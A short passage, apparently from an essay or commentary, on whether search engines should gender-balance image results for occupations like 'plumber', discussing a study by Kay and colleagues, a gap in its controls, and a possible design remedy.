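The disagreement over balancing is partly about who should decide what users see. Someone who searches for "plumber" hasn't asked to have their stereotypes corrected, and a company that adjusts the results for the user's benefit is making a choice on the user's behalf. Leaving the results unchanged is also a choice, but that doesn't settle which one is right.

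Kay and colleagues believe that a balanced page wouldn't lose much perceived quality if the minority gender looked as professional as the majority in the pictures. They tested this only in part. Participants still preferred stereotypical pages after the analysis controlled for the appearance of the picture each participant chose, but it didn't control for the other seven pictures on the page.

A designer could also replace poor pictures of women with good ones while keeping the number of women and men the same, which should avoid the penalty for going against the stereotype.
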